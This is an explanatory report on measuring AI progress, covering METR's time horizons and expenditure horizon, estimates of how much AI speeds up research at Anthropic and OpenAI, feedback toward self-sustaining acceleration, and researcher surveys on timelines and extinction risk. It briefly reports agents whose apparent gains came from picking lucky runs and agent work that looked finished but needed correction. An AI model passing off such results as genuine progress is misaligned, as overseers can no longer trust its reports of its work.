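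A task that takes a person twice as long need not be twice as hard for AI, so measuring the time horizon in hours does not avoid this problem. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied how human completion time relates to difficulty for AI, using 26 models and METR's 228 tasks. They found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

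This might explain part of the apparent acceleration, because the leading models passed through the easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025. But it can't explain the growth that followed, because Nguyen and Fithian found that outside the easy stretch, equal multiples of human time were close to equal steps in difficulty. The horizon rose from 1 hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later, doubling every 3.3 months. Even the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, 5 hours, implies a doubling about every five months.

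Lewis could rightly reply that their measure of difficulty is itself only one choice among many. "AI is ten times more capable than a year ago" has no clear meaning, but we can clearly say that, on a particular kind of task, AI can now finish work that takes people about ten times as long as the work it could finish a year ago. Ord, who has criticised other aspects of the chart, thought such a clear trend across very different tasks suggested that METR was measuring something real.

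### The cost of a longer horizon

A longer horizon could also reflect higher spending. In another article, Ord pointed out that if the cost of running AI grows as fast as the horizon, AI stays as cheap relative to human labor as before. If the cost grows faster, part of the progress on the chart comes from spending more, and AI could reach a milestone long before anyone could afford to use it widely.

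An analysis on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used METR's data to check this. For tasks at their 50% horizon, the leading models cost about 3% as much as people, and this share had not risen as the models improved. The figure covers only successful attempts. If half the attempts fail and cost about as much as the successful ones, the share is still only about 6%, plus the cost of finding out which attempts failed.

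Scoring each task as a success or a failure also suits AI research poorly, because the aim there is often to make something a little better, such as a training method that takes 1% less time, and more effort usually brings more improvement. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure for such work called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than people on any smaller budget, and less on any larger one.

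The two lines cross because agents usually stop making progress sooner than people do. Cunningham (2026), a METR researcher, observes in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents tend either to do a task more cheaply than people or to be unable to do it at all. Spending on an agent therefore solves many problems quickly, but further spending achieves little.

METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as little time as possible. METR started from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. It first estimated the cost of human progress by interviewing two frequent contributors, whose answers suggested that making training 1% faster took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500.

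In an invented example, an agent finds a 1.2% improvement for $3,000 and then nothing more. People would also reach 1.2% for $3,000, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000. With $10,000, people would reach 4%, while the agent would still be at 1.2%.

The real results were similar, with METR estimating expenditure horizons of between $0 and $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the final versions, so they had only been picking out lucky runs. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains, of about 1% and 1.5% according to The Decoder. METR thought that only about 70% of even the best models' changes were good enough for the contest's organiser to accept.

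METR concluded that agents working alone did not have a dramatic effect on progress in this contest, although people working with agents might do much better. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the agents, because their costs included experiments, which made up 70 to 90% of the total in most runs, while the human price covered only labour. METR thought a more efficient set-up would not change the horizons much, because the agents' gains had already levelled off. The human price is very uncertain, and a single contest can't represent AI research as a whole. The results also predate Claude Opus 5 and other newer models.

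These modest results are consistent with the long time horizons of the same period. Many of METR's software tasks are new to the agent but fairly ordinary for an expert, whereas dozens of people had already spent more than a year looking for improvements in the speedrun. If agents' gains stop levelling off sooner than people's, the lines showing their gains will no longer cross and the expenditure horizon will be undefined. METR notes that if this happened throughout AI research, it would meet many definitions of automated research.

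### Why a trend replaced single victories

In 2016 people argued about the pace of AI from one Go match, but ten years later they were more likely to argue about METR's chart. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes the chart as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for the longest horizon. The scientists who lead the International AI Safety Report also used it. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl about their first update for governments, cites the growth in the best horizon from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025.

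Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon get nearly everything right on an ordinary AI test, and researchers then write a harder one whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones. METR used the time tasks take humans as a common unit for easy and hard tests, so it could compare GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, with models that write complex programs.

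After AlphaGo beat Ke Jie in 2017, there was no stronger human player to test it against, so further matches with people could not show how fast Go programs were improving. METR had the same problem when models reached 16-hour tasks, but it could add longer ones.

The chart also includes failures. A company can choose when to announce a match and which opponent to play, and a program that loses in private may never become news. Developers do not choose which results count on METR's chart. METR picks the tasks and publishes results for public models whenever it has an estimate it trusts, though it lacks the staff to test every model.

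A trend shows how fast AI is improving, and forecasters can check it against later results. AlphaGo's win showed that a program had reached a certain level by March 2016, but not whether the next advance would take one year or ten. Extending the trend in the first version of METR's chart gave a horizon of about 7 hours for late 2026. The actual figure was much higher, which is evidence that the old rate no longer held and stronger evidence that progress had not stalled.

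Still, a trend may not continue. The handicap that Go programs needed against top professionals had stopped falling before AlphaGo, and then a new method broke that trend. METR's trend could also speed up if developers find a better method, or slow down if existing methods stop working on longer tasks.

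## How much AI coding speeds up AI research

METR's chart shows what AI can do alone, but the worry about AI building better AI depends on how much it speeds up research as a whole. Reports on this often mix up four quantities:

- coding speed, or how much faster people produce a given piece of code with AI
- a researcher's output, which also includes choosing questions, planning experiments and interpreting results
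- a company's research pace, or how quickly it finds better ways to build models, which also depends on computing power for experiments
- the growth of model ability, which also depends on how much computing power the company uses to train its models

A large gain in coding speed can therefore lead to a much smaller gain in model ability. Figures from Anthropic in 2026 ranged from less than 2 times to 12 times, largely because they described different quantities.

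### From lines of code to a researcher's output

Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic itself thought this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, since it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In July, Kwa worked out what the figure would imply if the new code were as good as the old. He used the Cobb-Douglas formula, which economists often use when output needs more than one input:

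U = M^β

U is the factor by which a researcher's output rises, M is the factor by which the amount of code rises, and β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa assumed that β was one half, roughly the middle of the answers he got when he asked people. With M equal to 8, U is 8^0.5, or about 2.83, so AI would be as useful as making every researcher work 2.83 times as fast at everything.

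The bottleneck formula gives a lower answer, a speed-up of 1.78 if coding is half the work and becomes eight times as fast. But that formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. Kwa points out that if every piece of research needed a fixed proportion of code, total code output could at most double, even if AI wrote code instantly, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. Code output rose eightfold, so researchers must have found uses for more code or wasted a lot of it.

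The usefulness of extra code depends on how easily it can replace other research work, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. For instance, researchers might run ten quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Kwa calculated what each value of σ would require if code output rose eightfold.

| σ | Increase in coding speed | Share of time now spent coding | Increase in researcher output |
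|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

When σ is low, extra code adds little, so researchers would write eight times as much only if AI made coding extremely fast, which would free most of their time for other work. When σ is high, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, so they would need a much smaller gain in speed to write the same amount. The two effects almost cancel out, so the answer stays near 2.8.

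The assumed share of time spent coding, β, matters far more. The same formula gives 1.87 when β is 0.3 and 4.29 when β is 0.7. Kwa said he was very uncertain about β.

His calculation also assumes that AI helps only with code, which makes the result too low. If AI made the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, the result would rise to 3.22. The result could also be too high, because he assumes that each new line of code is worth as much as an old one and that researchers divide their time to produce the most research. Some may write extra code because it has become fun.

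### Correcting for wordy and unnecessary code

AI often writes more lines of code than a person would to do the same thing. In METR's trial of early 2025, ten developers worked on tasks both with and without AI, and they wrote about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it. Correcting for this reduces the increase in code from 8 times to about 4.4 times, and the increase in researcher output from 2.83 times to 2.09 times. The correction is rough because the interval around 1.83 runs from 1.22 to 2.57 and the AI tools in the trial are now out of date.

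Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up routine code much more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. Corrected for wordiness, this version gave a range of 1.84 to 2.08. He doubts that wordiness accounts for more than about half of the measured code. Anthropic's output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI probably already wrote most of the code. It rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level over the next two quarters, even though the newer models did not seem much wordier.

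Some of the code may also have little value. Kwa has seen METR staff use AI to build a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check, which few people would do by hand. His colleague Nate Rush found a doubling of researcher output plausible but thought Kwa had concluded too much from one measure. Rush suggested that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and roughly half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. By Kwa's formula, researcher output would then rise by a factor of only 1.58.

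Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but the evidence he cites fits anything from roughly 1.5 to 3, because nobody outside Anthropic can check how useful the extra code was.

### From researchers to a company's research pace

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, has suggested that research pace might depend on the two roughly as follows:

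research pace = (researcher output)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

Kwa held computing power constant in this formula to isolate the effect of AI. If researcher output is multiplied by 2.83, the pace of research is multiplied by 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. The speedup is smaller when researchers produce less useful code.

| Assumption about the code | Increase in researcher output | Increase in research pace |
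|---|---|---|
| 8 times as much, as useful as before | 2.83 times | 1.77 times |
| 4.4 times as much after correcting for wordiness | 2.09 times | 1.50 times |
| The same correction, with less help on high-stakes code | 1.84 to 2.08 times | 1.40 to 1.50 times |
| 2.5 times as much useful code, as Rush suggested | 1.58 times | 1.29 times |

By this formula, a company needs a 3.5-fold increase in researcher output to double its research pace. Kwa's result is therefore consistent with Anthropic's statement when it released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company said AI's contribution was well short of doubling its pace of progress and came mostly from engineering rather than research judgement.

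In a March survey, Anthropic's staff had given much higher figures, with a median estimate that AI had quadrupled their output. If that meant they were working four times as fast at everything, research would have sped up by a factor of 2.1, which contradicts the company's statement. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt called a fourfold gain of this kind very unlikely and said that believing it would make him expect advanced AI much sooner.

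### What METR found at Anthropic

Kwa had to start from one number about code, but the following month METR got access to much better data. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the review. They held around 15 interviews and examined test scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that they neither asked to try the unreleased models nor received access to them. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work.

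The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score of model ability. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Unreleased models affected this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times without the newest ones. People who judge progress by public releases may therefore not notice an acceleration until some months after it begins.

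The 1.9 estimate is less certain than its interval suggests, because the interval reflects uncertainty in each model's score but not in how METR analysed the scores. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. METR also drew on evidence it couldn't publish, and judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times, and its team did not fully agree.

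METR was confident that Anthropic had not sped up by increasing its training compute faster than before. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and thought other causes had probably been important in late 2025. If growth is 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised growth to 1.72 times the old rate.

METR's 1.9 looks close to Kwa's 1.77, but it measures growth in model ability, while Kwa's figure measures the pace of research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the earlier growth in ability came from better methods and half from more training compute. If compute's contribution kept growing at its old rate, a research pace of 1.77 would raise overall growth to only 0.5 × 1.77 + 0.5, or about 1.4 times the old rate. To reach 1.9, the company would have to find better methods 2.8 times as fast as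 before. METR noted that a clear acceleration would be surprising, both for this kind of reason and because improvements tend to get harder to find. Either AI helped much more by October than in the spring, or something else contributed, or the index overstates the gain.

### Staff polls and missing evidence

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had voted by adding emoji to a message, and because programmers in its own first trial had believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. Under Greenblatt's formula, if researchers really produced 12 times as much, research would move 3.9 times as fast, about double METR's estimate of how fast the models were improving.

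In an interview, one researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that AI had let them try far more ideas. Staff also said that AI mostly assisted researchers and did not yet make major contributions alone, though METR saw signs that this could soon change.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reported that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

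The argument about other developers is reasonable, but Anthropic also had a commercial interest in secrecy and was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR warned that the public had to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal. Its conclusion still deserves some weight, since METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

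In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a document that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as finding that the public version understated the acceleration overall.

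A speedup just below twofold matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a large acceleration as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Catching up, hiring and spending

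A company that is behind its competitors can improve quickly by adopting their methods. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up in this way. METR's own analysis gives him some support. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times when the data include models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that its models might be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. It also acknowledged that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast.

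Catching up should produce only a temporary burst, because once the company has caught up, it has no more of other people's methods to adopt. Brinsa reports that METR found a lasting change more plausible than a single jump because of the newest unreleased models. This suggests that catching up isn't the whole explanation, but a few months of data can't settle the question.

Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They left open how much came from AI. Their finding doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's finding about training compute, because companies also spend on staff, data, experiments and running AI agents. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the largest factor.

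Spending on agents fits both explanations, because a company that pays for more agents is using both more money and more AI. The distinction still matters for forecasting, because gains from better models may continue on the same budget, while gains from buying more and more agent time will slow when the budget stops growing.

The choice of tests may also affect how fast Anthropic appears to be moving. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than the original index, which depends more on advanced mathematics. Progress on code would therefore count for more in Anthropic's index. He thinks this makes the index more relevant to AI research but a worse guide to AI in general.

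Reasoning models are a less likely explanation for the recent change. The acceleration that Epoch AI linked to them began in 2024. METR's comparison period starts in March of that year, so the old rate should already include much of their effect.

### OpenAI's figures for research tasks

OpenAI has published more detail than Anthropic about what its agents do. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

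In November, OpenAI reported that its agents were completing more research tasks without help. From March to October, the share they completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

Agents' success varied greatly between kinds of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT.

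| Kind of work | Tasks completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

The low rates for writing code are surprising, given how much AI had improved at programming. One possible reason is that writing code takes longer and affects systems that many people depend on, while an agent can monitor a training run by reading numbers and reporting problems. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that people often had to correct work that looked finished.

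OpenAI warned that part of the rise in success might come from changes in the tasks researchers gave agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). If researchers learned what agents were good at and gave them more of those tasks, success would rise even without better models. If they gave agents harder tasks instead, the figures would understate the improvement.

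In OpenAI's September data, a person stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents produced. Researchers credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But some of those who worked on GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights.

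### Much more use, modestly faster progress

The amount of work OpenAI gives to agents has grown far more than its measured progress. By October, agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, up from half a day in May. At list prices, the median researcher's use cost $2,400 a day. Researchers also ran more experiments, reaching a record number per person in August, though OpenAI pointed out that they also had much more computing power.

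Model ability grew only slightly faster than the earlier trend. On OpenAI's version of the Epoch index, the company's best models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the industry since late 2024. OpenAI's rate was 17% higher, a much smaller increase than the 90% METR estimated at Anthropic.

The 17% is weak evidence about how much agents were helping by October. OpenAI's figure is an average that begins in August 2025, and until June 2026 its agents worked fewer total hours than its researchers. A recent acceleration would therefore have little effect on the average. The comparison is also between one company and the whole industry, and it uses two versions of the index and overlapping periods.

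Another rough estimate comes from an OpenAI survey that asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's people or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Giving up 40% of the people implies that having agents is worth as much as making the team 1 / 0.6, or 1.67, times as large. In Greenblatt's formula, that would multiply the pace of research by at most about 1.32, because adding people usually helps less than making everyone faster. The answer about computing power gives a multiplier of (1 / 0.7)^0.45, or 1.17.

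These numbers are well below what Anthropic's staff reported. Asking people about a trade may produce more careful answers than asking how productive they feel, because they have to think about what they would lose. But nobody had to make the trade, and a team might cope more easily without some of its computing power for three months than for three years.

In late November OpenAI released another measure of progress, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If a model always gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and lower is better. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and then improved a lot by GPT-6.2. This suggests that pretraining began improving quickly again in 2026, but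 not that AI caused the improvement. Perplexity also doesn't measure what models learn in later training, which produced most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. Toby Ord worried that the sudden change might partly be an artefact of how OpenAI measured perplexity.

### Why real tasks seem to lag behind benchmarks

Naam used OpenAI's data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. By his calculation, OpenAI's agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. The 16 minutes already includes an increase he made to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. Google published similar data when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model, and Naam puts the equivalent figure at about nine minutes.

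He compared these times with projections from METR's time horizons. In METR's data, the 80% horizon roughly doubled with each five-point gain on the Epoch index, so he used the companies' index scores to estimate how long their horizons should be. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's actual horizon and 41 times Google's. He also found that OpenAI's actual horizon had grown much more slowly since June than the benchmark trend would predict.

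Part of this result depends on using an 80% success rate. Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's success rates for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks gives these rough horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Each month's curve is based on only two points, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of those tasks, though the October figure happens to match Naam's. Over seven months, the horizon hardly grew at 80% success but more than doubled at 50%, a rate of one doubling about every five months. That is still fast, though slower than METR's latest estimate of one doubling every 3.6 months. Naam's claim of slow growth is therefore true of work that agents do reliably, but much less true of tasks they complete about half the time.

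An agent may fail at a short task for reasons mostly unrelated to length, such as a vague request or a missing password, and better models don't necessarily fix those problems. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and working tools, so success on them rises closer to 100% as tasks get shorter.

The two sets of data may also count hours differently. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and such newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as regular staff on METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates refer to employees who already know the code, Naam's 33-fold gap shrinks to between 1.8-fold and 6.6-fold. Naam was aware of this problem but allowed for only about a tenfold difference. At 50% success, METR's longest horizon of 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours at OpenAI, and differences in familiarity could explain that entire gap.

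Naam is right that a horizon of 27 hours does not mean a company can give an agent a day's work that an expert would find difficult and expect a good result. His comparison is weaker evidence that the benchmark trend is wrong, because METR's tasks stay the same while researchers keep changing what they delegate. AI can also speed up research even if its horizons on real tasks are short. An agent that reliably does 16-minute tasks can save a researcher a lot of time by doing dozens of them a day, and METR found that most of the gain at Anthropic came from this kind of assistance.

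### When faster research feeds on itself

A one-time doubling of the pace of research would bring future models sooner, but it would become a runaway process only if each better model sped up research enough to produce the next one even faster. In a METR (2026) note on a paper they wrote with seven other economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham ask whether the feedback from models to research is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because its definitions vary so much.

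The answer depends on how much research speeds up as models improve and how much harder further improvements become to find. As an invented example, suppose each generation of models takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before it, while a company's staff and computing power stay the same. The table shows how many months each generation would take.

| Effect of each new generation on research | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
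|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faster | 12 | 18 | 27 | 41 |
| 1.2 times as fast | 12 | 15 | 19 | 23 |
| Twice as fast | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |

If each generation of AI makes research 1.2 times as fast, AI helps a great deal by the fourth generation, but progress still slows down. Progress speeds up on its own only if the gain from each generation is larger than the increase in difficulty, which is 1.5 times in this example. METR's review of Anthropic measured how much faster progress had become, which doesn't show whether the company's gains are outpacing the increase in difficulty. Whitfill and Cunningham say the most uncertain part of their analysis is the effect of better models on how quickly new methods are found.

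Even if progress starts out accelerating, it could slow once companies run short of data, computing power for training or running models, or capacity for experiments. The two researchers did not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They described their estimates as a loose first draft, which makes them a reason to take that possibility seriously rather than a forecast.

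Computing power is the most widely discussed limit. In Greenblatt's formula, more work by people or AI can make up for a lack of it. If researchers' output grew to 100 times its current level with no extra computing power, research would still go about 12.6 times as fast. But if every new idea needs an experiment of a certain size, faster researchers will soon be waiting for computers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how far researchers' work and computing power can substitute for each other, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. The data are almost entirely from when people did the research, so the relationship may be different when AI does much of it.

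AI might also run out of the kinds of improvement it can find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. A robot that reaches only the lower branches fills baskets quickly at first, and then people have to pick the rest. Similarly, progress would speed up after each new model and then slow again, unless a much more capable model soon followed. Agents in the NanoGPT speedrun showed much the same pattern, making small gains and then stopping.

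This also makes it hard to detect a lasting acceleration by counting discoveries. METR's *Notes* describes how Cunningham and Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms in August 2026 to see whether language models had raised the rate. A sudden rise in discoveries could mean that AI had permanently sped up a field, or that it was working through problems people could have solved but had not got round to. The two would look the same at first. If discoveries kept coming quickly after the easier problems were gone, that would be much stronger evidence of a lasting acceleration.

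METR saw no sign at Anthropic of a limit that would stop further progress within the next 12 months. But it was not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible limits changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of those limits from the public report.

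## How forecasts and warnings about AI risk changed, 2016 to 2026

AI researchers' forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive hardly changed in the six years after AlphaGo's win. As a group, they gave it an even chance of arriving by 2061 when surveyed in 2016, and by 2060 when surveyed in 2022. In the 2023 survey, after the release of ChatGPT, that date was 2047. Their estimates of the risk changed much less. The most urgent warnings came in 2026, and many were about AI that helps build AI.

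### Four surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Each time, it asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This appears in the table as "human-level AI".

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of human-level AI by | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | Chance of extinction or disempowerment: median (mean) |
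|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% | 5% (15.7%) |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% | 5% (16.2%) |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | – | 10% (18.3%) |

The sample sizes are from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 results and compared them with earlier rounds. AI Impacts did not publish the 2024 results until September 2026, and the figures here are from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

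The last two columns come from different questions. For the "extremely bad" figure, respondents assumed that human-level AI would exist at some point and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the last column, they gave the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

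AlphaGo does not seem to have made researchers expect human-level AI sooner, since the 2016 survey gave later dates than surveys from before the match. When the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked a similar question in 2012 and 2013, the median answer was 2040 (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom, 2016). When AI Impacts asked in the same way, the median was 2057. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) called this surprising given the recent progress, but less so because the new survey had used a stricter definition.

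Forty-nine of the 2016 respondents answered another survey in 2019, two years after AlphaGo Zero. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that their forecast date seemed to move later, from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the shift could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that progress in Go had led them to expect an earlier date.

The forecast dates are unreliable because they depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, respondents asked to name a year for a given probability put human-level AI 17 years away, while those asked to name a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. In 2024, researchers gave 2042 when asked when machines could do every task, but 2098 when asked about every *occupation*. Changes between surveys are more informative, because AI Impacts asked the main question in the same ways each time.

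Forecasts also depend on who makes them. Only about 10% of those invited in 2024 responded, and Portfolio notes that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that AI researchers may be unusually optimistic about what their field can achieve.

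### Earlier dates without much more fear

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' forecast date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier, but they did not become more worried about the result. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The share who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Answers to the question about extinction or disempowerment barely changed.

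In the next survey the date moved another five years earlier, and the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment doubled from 5% to 10%, though the mean rose by only about two percentage points. Many people answer such questions in round numbers, so a few moving from 5% to 10% would be enough to double the median. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents had given at least 10%, depending on the wording, and in 2024, 51% did across all wordings combined.

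Researchers can expect human-level AI sooner without changing their risk estimates, because the main questions about risk set no deadline. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human-level AI has a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe whenever it arrives. If the chance of its arriving within ten years rises from 10% to 30%, the chance of such a catastrophe within ten years rises from 0.5% to 1.5%. A researcher could therefore triple their estimate of near-term risk and still give AI Impacts the same answer.

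Stuart Russell argued in 2016 that faster progress leaves less time for safety research, which should raise the 5% estimate as well. Few researchers seem to have reasoned this way in 2023. The share who said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic barely changed, from about 35% in 2023 to 34% in 2024, although the share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%.

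*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a better guide to near-term risk because it surveyed 272 experts about harm by 2030. They gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if companies and governments carried on as usual. Even with practical safeguards, they put five risks above 10%, including dangerous capabilities and the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks. The survey defined a catastrophe as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. A costly cyberattack that killed nobody would count, so these figures are not comparable with estimates of extinction.

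### The 2016 questions on Go, code and mathematics

The 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could, if it chose to, do it within a year.

AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol, so the question on Go was about AI beating the best players after training on only as many games as they had played. AI Impacts suggested that Lee had played perhaps 50,000 games and AlphaGo a hundred million. People who named a year gave such a win an even chance within 8.5 years, or by about the end of 2024, while people who named a probability gave it just 10% within ten years.

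AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day training run, almost a hundred times Lee's total, and its best-known successors also needed millions. The less hopeful group therefore looks closer to the truth. However, laboratories had little reason to try training with far fewer games once their programs were far stronger than any human, so the fact that none succeeded is weak evidence that they couldn't have.

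The question on code was about AI writing short, readable Python programs for simple jobs such as sorting a list. Both ways of asking gave an even chance of success within ten years, or by 2026. OpenAI's Codex was writing such programs by 2021. The survey's version was harder in one respect, because the system would get only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted, while Codex had been trained on a great deal of existing code. Even so, the forecast was probably several years too late, though the error was moderate because respondents had given a 10% chance of success within three years.

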